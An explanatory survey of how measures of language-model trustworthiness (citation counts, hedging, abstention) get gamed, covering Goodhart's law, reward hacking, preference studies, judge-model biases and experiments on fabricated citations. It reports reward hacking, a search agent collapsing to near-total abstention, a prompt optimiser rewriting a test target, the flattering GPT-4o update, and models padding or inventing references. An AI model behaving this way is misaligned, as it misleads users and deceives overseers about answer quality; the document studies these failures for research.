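# Proxy gaming in measures of language model citations, hedging and factual reliability

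## How a measure of trustworthiness comes to be gamed

Proxy gaming means raising a measured quantity without raising the thing it stands for. The term implies no intent. With language models, the problem arises because nobody can directly measure how far an answer deserves trust, so people count proxies for it: citations, hedging phrases, true statements and refusals. Once developers train models on a proxy, or use it to choose between models, the count can rise while the support for the answers stays the same or gets worse.

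Suppose a user asks an assistant whether coffee raises blood pressure. The assistant replies that caffeine raises it for a few hours, and that the rise is probably smaller in people who drink coffee every day. One version of the reply cites a trial that measured the short-term rise and a review that compared daily drinkers with other people. Another version has the same two sentences but eight citations. One is the trial, five are real papers that don't address blood pressure, on topics such as coffee and sleep or coffee and liver disease, and two do not exist. Ranking the answers by number of citations would put the second version first, even though it is worse.

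Each version makes two claims, where a claim is a single checkable statement taken from an answer. A source supports a claim when its content shows the claim to be true. In the version with eight citations, only the statement about the first few hours has support. The two papers that do not exist are fabricated citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes such failures of existence from failures of faithfulness, such as the five irrelevant papers. "Probably" is a hedge, a word or phrase that expresses uncertainty. If the assistant had replied "I don't know", that would have been an abstention, and it would have scored zero on a citation count, however sensible it was.

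People seldom open every source, so developers often use a judge model, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers, to compare the two versions. If the judge model receives the answers without the text of the sources, the only difference in its input is the length of the reference list. Experiments can test whether judge models and human readers favour the longer list.

Measuring support directly gives a different ranking. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes citation recall, the share of claims that their cited sources support, as the standard metric of citation quality. The short list scores 2 out of 2 on this metric, and the long list scores 1 out of 2. Quantity and accuracy also diverge in real systems. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) tested systems that search the web and write long cited reports. Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research averaged 111.21 "effective citations"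 per report, far more than any other system, but its citation accuracy was well below that of Perplexity Deep Research. This isn't evidence that Google gamed anything, but a buyer who went by the count would have picked a different product from one who went by accuracy.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The better-known wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

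*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a measure fails, which the adage itself does not explain. In the paper's set-up, a "regulator" cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold on M.

Any imperfect metric contains noise, and whoever picks the highest scorers picks for the noise along with the goal. This is regressional Goodhart, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no choice of metric avoids it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. For citations, imagine a developer who generates a hundred answers and keeps the one with the most references. Part of its lead reflects better research, and part reflects habits such as citing the same paper after every sentence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling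 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the size of the loss for the simple case where the metric equals the goal plus independent, normally distributed noise:

expected G above average = (M above average) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

If the goal and the noise vary equally, an answer that scores six points above average on the metric can be expected to score three points above average on the goal. This kind of noise makes the real gain smaller than the measured gain but does not reverse it.

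In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes a metric into a range where its old relationship to trustworthiness no longer holds and can even reverse. Among ordinary answers, one with two or three hedges may well be more careful than one with none. But if a developer extrapolates from this and selects for hedges until every sentence has one, readers can no longer tell the doubtful statements from the certain ones. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to foresee, because behaviour changes sharply as selection pressure grows.

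Causal Goodhart comes from intervening instead of selecting. When a careful author reads a source, the reading produces both the sound statement and the reference beside it. An operator who instructs a model to cite at least eight sources gives the references a new cause, unrelated to reading. Manheim and Garrabrant's most direct case is "metric manipulation", in which the regulator changes the metric and nothing else, as a teacher might alter grades. A product that prints "I may be mistaken" above every answer manipulates a count of hedges in this way.

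Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the possibly apocryphal story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. The same would happen with citations if a buyer announced that the contract would go to the assistant with the most references per answer, and a vendor responded by attaching every page the search engine returned.

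The mechanisms often occur together, and they differ in how much harm they do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further is useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between metric and goal, and that the strong form becomes more likely when very large discrepancies are not too rare. A raw citation count may be prone to the strong form, because a reference list can grow almost without limit while the number of claims it could support stays fixed. This is an inference, as their proof does not deal with citations.

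### Post-training

With language models, much of this pressure acts during post-training. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is the training that follows. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) uses three stages, and *Olmo 3* (2025) follows the same order. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better and one as worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from a fixed rule, as when a program checks a sum, or from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answer people would prefer. OpenAI described a similar process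 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and said the things it tries to reward include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is proxy gaming that arises because the proxy is the reward a model trains on. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write π for a policy, meaning a particular way of behaving, P(π) for the average proxy reward it earns, and T(π) for the average true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

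P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′).

Suppose the proxy reward P is the number of citations and the true reward T is the number of supported claims. Let π be the habit of answering the coffee question with two good citations, and π′ the habit of answering it with eight poor ones. Moving from π to π′ raises P from 2 to 8 and lowers T from 2 to 1.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, all equally worth cleaning. If the robot earns a reward for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy is incomplete but still unhackable, because no change in which rooms it cleans can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. If only the attic earns a reward, the robot scores better by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which leaves the owner worse off. An incomplete measure may therefore be safe, but a small change in what it leaves out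 can make it hackable. However, across all policies, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward cannot guide training.

Skalse and colleagues concede that this test is conservative. A proxy fails if a harmful swap exists anywhere, even one that training would never make. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some starting policy is hackable if fully optimising it leads to a lower true reward than the starting policy achieved. By that standard, a citation count would fail only if a model that maximised it ended up less trustworthy than before.

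Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, applies the stricter definition to references. The objective is an answer that is sourced, but the proxy rewards any answer that looks sourced. The difference shows only when someone checks the references, which takes a lot of work and tends to be skipped in preference pipelines.

How the two quantities move under growing pressure is something Gao and colleagues measured. Human judgments cost too much to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people, and smaller proxy reward models learned from its preferences. The team then raised the proxy score by reinforcement learning and, separately, by best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went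 on climbing. For best-of-n the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have drifted from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and α and β depend on the proxy reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β the whole gain has gone. The team settled on the formula with n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000. Proxy reward models that had learned from more comparisons held up better. The experiment used GPT-3-era models, and its "truth" was itself a model, so the numbers do not carry over to human readers; the rise and fall is the part that matters for later sections.

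### Three routes of pressure

Developers can optimize for a measure by using it as a training reward, using it to choose among versions of a model, or changing prompts and products to improve the score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, similarly distinguishes between weights, selection and text, and argues that a defence that works for one may not work for another.

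*DR Tulu* (2025) trains a research agent with a reward for citations. The scoring process extracts the claims from each report, checks that every cited identifier matches a passage the agent retrieved, and uses a judge model to rate whether the cited passages support each claim fully, partly or not at all. A model gains little from inventing identifiers under such a reward. Padding may be easier, because the judge model checks the relevance of all the passages cited for a claim together, so a citation that adds no support could pass if it appears beside a good one.

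Even a small reward for abstaining can lead a model to decline almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent on multi-step questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent trained from scratch with no reward for abstaining got 49.3% of questions right. With a reward of 0.05, it declined 99.9% of them and got none right. An agent that had first imitated 5,000 worked searches declined only 23.9%, even at a reward of 0.20.

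Choosing among versions of a model can game a measure even if no version was trained on it. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the leaderboard let a few companies test many private variants and publish only the best score. In simulation, testing ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points. Submitting several variants gave an advantage even when the underlying models were identical, which is a pure case of regressional Goodhart. The same can happen when a company builds ten candidates and ships the one with the most citations per answer.

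Prompts and products change faster than model weights, and changing them can also affect a measure. *PrefPO* (2026) reports that TextGrad, a program for improving prompts automatically, rewrote an instruction to produce "at least 50" sentences as "exactly 65", apparently to pass the test more often. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the optimiser wrote a memorised answer key into the prompt, although this did not improve the score. In Naboulsi's experiment on twelve models with fixed weights, asking for at least two academic citations raised the average from 0.87 to 1.48 per answer. Interface changes can also raise a count of links per answer, whatever their purpose. Google announced in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* that it was increasing the number of inline links in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, and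 said the aim was to help people explore the web.

One episode at OpenAI involved all three. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The training had included a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI believes helped to weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI relied on those results. After the release, it first changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and then restored the earlier version of the model.

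None of these routes requires the model to intend to game the measure. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, regardless of why they scored well. Best-of-n sampling never changes the weights, yet the gold score still falls once selection goes too far. When a developer picks a version or edits a prompt, any intention is the developer's, and in the adversarial case it is the vendor's. Zhang and colleagues call their collapsed agent an instance of catastrophic reward hacking, but it earned only about 0.05 per question, and the agent that had learned to search would have earned nearly ten times as much. A system trying to maximise its reward would have done better than this agent, which training had led to the reward that was easiest to reach.

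These mechanisms do not rule out intent. Naboulsi does not claim that fabricated citations involve deception, but describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning in 80 environments known to be open to reward hacking and flagged reasoning aimed at pleasing the grader in 27% of episodes. A citation count is the same with or without such reasoning, so evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere.

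## Whether people and judge models reward the number of citations

If the people or judge models who choose between answers prefer those with more citations, a model trained on their choices will learn to cite more, even if the developer never counts citations. The evidence on whether they have this preference conflicts. Visitors to a public website tended to vote for answers with more citations, while researchers comparing answers to scientific questions tended to vote against them. In a controlled experiment, people trusted an answer more if it had a citation, but five citations did not increase trust more than one did. Judge models' preferences differ from people's and from one another's.

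### Votes by the public

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies Chatbot Arena's method to models that search the web. Visitors ask their own questions and vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, it collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Only about a fifth of the questions were simple factual lookups. Answers to those cited 5.7 sources on average, and answers to requests for recommendations cited 6.9, so most of the votes probably compare a longer list of sources with a shorter one, not with an answer that cites none.

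To turn votes into scores, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors by paired contests. Each language model m has a strength β_m, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Equal strengths give 50%. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group behind Chatbot Arena, adds features of the answers themselves:

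P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

Here z is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length, and γ is the weight of that feature in the vote. LMSYS divides the difference by the total, (A − B)/(A + B), and then normalises the result so that the coefficients of different features are comparable. The two coffee answers have eight citations and two, so their proportional difference is 6/10, or 0.6. For answers with 80 citations and 74, it would be about 0.04, although the gap is again six. Because each model has its own strength term, a good model that happens to cite a lot does not by itself make γ positive.

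Miroyan and colleagues estimated a coefficient (γ) of 0.209 for the number of citations. Between two equally strong models, an answer that is one unit ahead on the normalised difference would win with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.209), or about 55%. The scale is proportional, so a unit isn't one extra citation. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334, which gives about 58%. The effect of citations was largest for requests for analysis and not significant for requests for guidance, such as help with debugging.

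The team then tested whether the quality of the citations mattered. They took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of question, paired each claim in the answers with its cited page, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash label the page as supporting, irrelevant to or contradicting the claim. Supporting pairs had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant pairs 0.273, which correspond to win probabilities of 57.1% and 56.8% per unit. Contradicting pairs had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues concluded that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations.

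That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. The analysis covers only about 800 conversations, a model supplied the labels (experts validated a subset), and the team calls its results purely correlational. The labels are also coarse. The prompt limited "irrelevant" to claims completely unrelated to the page, and it had no label for a page that is on the right subject but doesn't establish the claim. When the team inspected the irrelevant cases, it found tangential sources and claims that differed subtly from the source. Voters could easily miss these problems even after opening the page. The result therefore doesn't show that voters would accept a paper on liver disease as evidence about blood pressure.

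Length could also explain all of these coefficients. An answer with more pairs of claims and citations, of any kind, is usually longer, and voters like longer answers. Miroyan and colleagues mention no control for length for either the 0.209 coefficient or the support coefficients. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, had earlier analysed about 7,000 votes from the first weeks. It found coefficients of 0.255 for length and 0.234 for citation count when it added each on its own. When it added both, along with the types of website cited, length and citation count were the only features that stayed significant, which largely rules out length as the full explanation for voters' preference for more citations. Neither analysis includes this check for irrelevant citations, so length may still explain part of their coefficient.

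King, Miroyan and Wu suggest in *Search Arena & What We're Learning About Human Preference* that references make an answer feel grounded and credible even if users never click on them. This is plausible, but the regressions use data on votes, not clicks. The votes are also fairly noisy. When three experts checked 100 votes, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from random voting.

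### Votes by researchers

Researchers tended to have the opposite preference. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a platform on which 102 researchers chose between two cited answers to a scientific question. The answers came from 23 models. Both models in a pair worked from the same retrieved documents, and the researchers could open the cited sources.

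Hou and colleagues used a relative of the Bradley-Terry model that also allows for differences between subjects and types of question. It includes the number of citations, their average age, the length of the answer, and how much of its content the other answer lacks. It also includes the diversity of the sources, measured by entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Eight citations to eight different works score 3, and eight citations to the same work score 0. In the coffee example, the long list scores 3 and the short list scores 1.

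When an answer's lead in citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. The same increase in its lead in diversity raised that chance by 1.8 points, but the confidence interval, 0.06 to 3.5, barely excludes zero. Neither length nor the age of the sources had a significant effect.

The regression estimates the effect of citation count with citation diversity held fixed. If an answer gains citations while its diversity stays the same, the extra citations mostly repeat works it has already cited. The researchers may therefore have disliked seeing the same few papers cited after every sentence, rather than a long list of different papers. An answer that adds new works raises both count and diversity. If each rose by one standard deviation, the two effects would add up to a loss of about 1.8 points.

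ResearchQA, a smaller dataset, contains 169 usable comparisons by 31 annotators with doctoral-level expertise, all between the same two models. Diversity again raised the win rate, by 11.7 points, and citation count again lowered it, by 6.5, so a one-step rise in both would raise it by about 5 points. These figures are rough because there are so few comparisons, and the interval for citation count almost reaches zero. Still, experts in both datasets preferred varied sources to repeated ones, though the results differ on whether a longer list of varied sources is worth having.

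ResearchQA also found that experts penalised visible citation errors. Some answers had numbered citations with no entry in the reference list, or entries that the text never cited. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered the win rate by 10.1 points.

### A controlled experiment on trust

All of these votes are observational, and answers that differ in citations differ in other ways too. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) instead assigned citations at random. On 13 March 2024, 303 paid participants each asked a website ten questions of their own. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, wrote the answers, and the site cut them to three sentences. Each participant saw either zero, one or five citations with every answer. Some of those who saw citations got the top results of a Google search on the answer, and the others got links taken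 at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

Mean trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was significant, but the increase from one to five was not. A developer who wants to look trustworthy would therefore get most of the gain from the first citation.

Random links lowered trust by 0.27 points on a ten-point scale relative to relevant ones. It is less clear whether they still raised trust compared with having no links. Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that trust rose even when the citations were random. In their regression, having a citation added 0.39 points, so a random citation would add only about 0.13. When participants had checked the random links, their mean trust was 7.55, which was not significantly different from the score without citations.

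Participants rarely checked the links. They moved the mouse over a link, which displayed its address, in just under 10% of the answers that had one (193 of 1,976). Among people who saw five links, 59 of 101 checked at least once, compared with 24 of 96 among those who saw one. People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, perhaps because checking reduced their trust or because they checked answers they already doubted. Coming across a random link did not make participants trust later answers less.

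The p-values overstate the strength of the main comparison because the test treats about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten of them. The site also searched for the relevant links after ChatGPT had written the text, so they were not the sources of the answers, and nobody established that the linked pages supported the claims. The experiment therefore compares on-topic links with off-topic ones.

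### Why the human results conflict

The most obvious difference between Search Arena and SciArena is who voted. Members of the public may take a long list of citations as a sign of thorough work, while researchers, who write reference lists themselves, may see padding. The ResearchQA results fit this explanation, since its annotators were experts too. But these three datasets can't separate the effect of expertise from that of question type, because only the experts judged scientific answers and only the public judged product recommendations and sports news. Having both groups vote on the same pairs of answers would separate the two effects, but nobody has done this.

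The researchers could open the cited works, but Search Arena's visitors also had links, so access alone may not explain much of the difference between the two groups. They may also differ in how often they check the sources. The trust experiment suggests that ordinary users seldom do, but there is no matching figure for the researchers, so this is a guess.

The results conflict even though both analyses controlled for length. Hou and colleagues found a negative effect of citation count, while Arena found a positive one.

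Diversity and content are better candidates. Search Arena's regressions include neither, so their coefficient for the number of citations combines the effects of new sources, repeated sources and anything else that accompanies a longer list, which may include better research. Search Arena's models ran their own searches, and a version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro that took in more web content won 63.9% of its contests, against 57.6% for the version that took in less. It also cited more sources. Separate strength terms account for the average difference between two such versions, but not for differences between individual answers, where a wide search may produce both a fuller answer and a longer list. Miroyan and colleagues note that factuality and coverage may correlate with the number of citations. In SciArena, both models had the same documents and the regression also controlled for unique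 content, so a long list was less likely to reflect a better search.

Search Arena's coefficient therefore measures how citation count relates to winning when everything that accompanies citations varies too. SciArena's measures that relationship with sources and content held roughly constant, which is closer to what padding does. The public's preference for citations may then be partly a preference for better answers. Search Arena's data are public, so anyone could test this by adding diversity and content to its regression, though neither team reports having done so.

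The trust experiment also seems to contradict Search Arena, since five citations raised trust no more than one did. The difference in format may explain this. Each participant saw the same number of citations every time and had nothing to compare it with, while a Search Arena voter sees two lists side by side and can easily tell which is longer. If that is the reason, a long list would help a model win votes on a leaderboard without making people who use that model on its own trust it more.

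### What judge models reward

Judge models rarely have access to the cited sources, so citations should influence them more easily. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues tested this by adding fake references to answers and found that they could sway judge models. This weakness is called authority bias, the tendency to give a statement more credit because it appears to come from an authority, regardless of what the authority wrote.

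Other work from the same year makes such a bias plausible, though it did not test references. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) took one strong model's answers, altered them in one respect at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone without changing the facts lowered it by 96%. The team also had four judge models give separate marks for style, correctness, safety, completeness and conciseness. The style marks correlated almost perfectly with the overall verdict, and more closely than the correctness marks did.

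Hou and colleagues gave newer judges the same SciArena comparisons that the researchers had voted on. The judges were three general-purpose models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B) and Skywork-Critic 70B, a model trained specifically to compare answers. They prompted the judges to consider "appropriate use of citations" but gave them no access to the cited works. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. The table gives the change in win rate, in percentage points, for a one standard deviation increase in each feature; "n.s." marks results that were not statistically significant.

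| Judge | Number of citations | Diversity of sources | Length | Unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | −3.5 | +1.8 | −1.2 (n.s.) | +4.2 |
| Llama | −2.1 | +7.5 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma | +1.4 (n.s.) | +5.2 | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen | −0.4 (n.s.) | +6.2 | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork | −12.8 | +7.0 | 0.0 (n.s.) | +9.2 |

None of the four judges significantly rewarded the number of citations. Repeating the same reference would not raise a model's score with Gemma or Qwen, and would lower it slightly with Llama and greatly with Skywork. All four rewarded citation diversity, about three to four times as strongly as the researchers did. A model could exploit this by citing many different works, and irrelevant papers would add as much diversity as good ones because the judges can't open them. If count and diversity each rose by one standard deviation, the effects in the table would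 add up to a gain of 5 to 7 points with Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and a loss of about 6 points with Skywork. Hou and colleagues did not test this combined effect, but it suggests that whether the padded coffee answer wins could depend on the choice of judge.

On the smaller ResearchQA set, no judge, including Skywork, showed a significant effect of citation count, but with only 169 comparisons the test may have lacked statistical power. The results for mismatched references are more informative. A judge can detect a citation with no entry in the reference list from the answer alone. The human annotators penalised such faults by about 10 points, but no judge penalised them significantly.

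The judges did respond to some errors in references, however. In a further test, Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left the text unchanged. They changed the publication years to future years or wrong past years, shuffled the words within titles, or swapped the web addresses among the entries. Each of the first three changes made all four judges less likely to choose the altered answer, by between 5.9 and 20.1 points. Swapping the addresses had a smaller effect, of 2 to 4 points, which was significant only for Gemma and Skywork.

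The judges don't seem to be checking whether references are genuine. A reference dated in the future is obviously wrong, yet every judge penalised wrong past years more heavily. The judges also hardly reacted to swapped addresses, which would send a reader to the wrong paper every time. They respond to how a reference list looks, in ways that are hard to predict. The test doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' result, because it corrupted existing references and did not add well-formed fake ones. A fake reference with a sensible title and a believable year might pass.

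These findings come from four open-weight models of 27 to 70 billion parameters, and larger commercial judges may behave differently. Even these four differ enough in their preferences that high overall agreement with human votes would not show how a judge treats citations.

### Correcting for the preference

One remedy is to estimate a feature's effect and remove it from the ranking. When LMSYS did this for length and formatting on Chatbot Arena, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth to eleventh, Grok-2 mini fell from sixth to eighteenth, and Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. When Arena used the same method on Search Arena to control for the number of citations, many models shared a rank, which suggests that citation counts accounted for a good part of the differences between them. When it controlled for length, citation count and type of source together, the top six models all lost points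 and the others' scores barely changed.

If some answers have more citations because the model did better research, correcting for citations also removes credit for that research. LMSYS acknowledges the same problem with length, since a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. Controlling for diversity and content, as Hou and colleagues did, would reduce the problem, but someone would have to decide which features count as mere style. The correction also changes only the ranking, so a developer who trains a preference model on the raw votes, or on surface features of the citations, still passes the voters' habits on to the model.

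Telling a judge model to ignore a feature seems to have little effect. Hou and colleagues reran the SciArena comparisons with an instruction not to let length influence the verdict, and 97 to 99% of the decisions stayed the same, even though three of the four judges strongly favored longer answers. They did not test a similar instruction for citations, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to work better. Asking the judges to reason step by step changed more decisions, but still only 5 to 16%.

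Hou and colleagues recommend giving judge models explicit criteria for a good citation and access to the cited documents through search or other tools. They make a similar recommendation for human annotators, who could use software that shows the relevant passage of each source. Either change would let the judge or annotator assess whether the sources support an answer instead of how many it cites. Neither has been tested on these datasets, and the trust experiment is a reason for caution about the human version, because participants ignored the links nine times out of ten even though they could reach them with one movement of the mouse.

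## Whether post-training makes models fabricate citations

Post-training could teach models to invent references, because raters seldom check them. But a model that cannot recall the right reference might invent one whatever its training rewarded. Naboulsi's single-author preprint is the fullest attempt to separate these causes. Naboulsi found a large rise in fabrication after post-training but could not show that the reward caused it.

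### How often models invent references

Fabrication rates depend heavily on whether a model is citing from memory. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* recounts a 2023 study in which Walters and Wilder checked references on 42 topics and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports rates from 10.2% to 98.4% for later models tested without web search. Claude Opus 4.8, since succeeded by newer Anthropic models, had the lowest rate across all responses, but it was one of only two models that ever declined to answer, and it answered only about half the time. If its refusals contained no references, about a fifth of the answers it did give contained a fabricated one.

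Newer models don't always fabricate fewer citations. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for references in four fields and checked them against three bibliographic databases. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fabricated 11.4% of its references, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated 56.8%, more than the older Haiku 3.5 at 48.8%. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because a web search for 75 of the references Naser had classed as fabricated found that 8 exist.

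Models rarely fabricate citations when they choose from sources they are given. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), eleven models picked references from a set of records, and at most 1.2% of any model's citations matched none of them. The rate was 0.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 and zero for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Search tools also fabricate few citations. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references from ChatGPT and Gemini tools of mid-2025 and found 22 fabrications, about 3%, none of them from ChatGPT Deep Research. Another 64% of the references were to real works but had mistakes in the bibliographic details.

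*Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million published biomedical papers in which the share with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

### Two explanations

The more familiar explanation for fabricated citations is that models memorize only some of the references in their training data. They still learn what references look like, so when a user asks for one they have not memorized, they produce a plausible combination of authors, title and journal. If this were the sole cause, fabrication would depend only on how hard a reference is to recall.

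Several findings fit this explanation. In *GhostCite* (2026), the share of fabricated citations rose with the publication year the models gave, from 27.61% for 2000 to 98.75% for 2025. All ten models Naser tested did worse when asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational" ones, with overall rates of 74.1% and 55.0%. Naser also describes a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28 to 29% on less familiar disorders.

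The other explanation is reward for looking sourced. If preference tuning favours any answer that has references, fabrication should rise with post-training, and rise further when a prompt makes sources seem wanted. Larger models would not necessarily cure it. (A broader theory, which the section on abstention covers, holds that ordinary grading rewards guesses of every kind.)

Both explanations can be true. A model gets a reference wrong because it lacks the knowledge, but reward would explain why it gives one at all instead of admitting that it does not know. Higher fabrication rates on hard topics are therefore not evidence against the reward explanation. A useful test has to hold a model's knowledge roughly constant while changing its training or prompt.

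### Naboulsi's experiment

Naboulsi assembled 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. Each subject has 100 questions of each of three kinds. "Known-real" questions are about prominent works, such as academic papers with at least 1,000 citations. "Obscure-but-real" questions are about works with 2 to 49 citations, which a model is unlikely to have memorised. "Unanswerable" questions are about works that do not exist, as Naboulsi confirmed by searching databases for near matches.

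The models were twelve open-weight checkpoints, or saved copies, from three families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family has a base model and copies saved after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning and at the end of training. Comparing copies within a family avoids comparing models that learned from different text.

Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, which makes 43,200 answers:

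- the question alone;
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations;
- the question with a statement that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation;
- the question with a request for at least three substantive paragraphs, which does not mention sources.

An answer counts as fabricating if at least one of its citations is fabricated. An answer without citations counts as honest. The main analysis leaves out 355 answers whose citations were all impossible to verify.

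Naboulsi registered the hypotheses, statistical formulas and decision rules before any model answered a question. The registered scoring turned out to have relied on some faulty database matches, so Naboulsi reports each main result under both the registered scoring and a corrected version. The figures below use the corrected scoring unless marked otherwise.

### The effect of asking for citations

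The request for citations raised the estimated fabrication rate in post-trained models from 34.2% to 73.7%. In base models, the rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8%. The difference between these two changes is the size of the interaction:

(73.70 − 34.18) − (0.77 − 9.04) = 47.8 percentage points

Under the registered scoring, the estimate is 33.5 points, from a regression that adjusts for differences between models and questions. The raw rates show the same pattern, rising from 39.5% to 68.9% in post-trained models and falling from 15.8% to 2.5% in base models.

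A longer answer has more room for citations, so length alone might explain the rise. The prompt that asked for three paragraphs tests this. Among post-trained models, fabrication was 28.4 points higher when the prompt asked for citations than when it asked for length, or 12.6 points higher under the registered scoring. Both figures exceed the 5-point threshold that Naboulsi set in advance. On unanswerable questions, however, the request for length produced more fabrication (68.1%) than the request for citations (60.8%) across all checkpoints.

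The statement that uncertainty is acceptable had the opposite effect, lowering the raw rate from 55.0% to 13.9% on unanswerable questions and from 29.4% to 8.2% on obscure works. Changing a prompt doesn't change the weights or what they store, so lack of knowledge cannot be the only cause. Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) saw a similar change in *ResearchMath-14K* when they gave a Qwen3 model 500 research-level mathematics problems. A prompt that required it to attempt the problem and identify unresolved steps cut the share of responses with fabricated citations from 38% to 7%.

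Naser goes further and calls fabrication "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic", because none of 3,030 responses contained a formal citation when the prompt had not asked for one. Naboulsi's results don't support this as a general rule, since post-trained models fabricated in about a third of their answers to the bare question. The results may differ because Naboulsi's questions are about particular works, which invites a citation even without an explicit request.

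The base models seldom follow instructions, and they mostly stopped citing when the prompt asked for citations, so the fall in their fabrication rate is not evidence that they cited more reliably. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 72B, and refitted the analysis on all fifteen. The Qwen base model's fabrication rate rose, much like a post-trained model's, from 47.8% of answers to the bare question to 71.7% when asked for citations. Across all fifteen models, asking for citations barely changed the base rate, from 11.9% to 10.1%, while the post-trained rate rose from 35.2% to 74.9%. The interaction was still 41.5 points.

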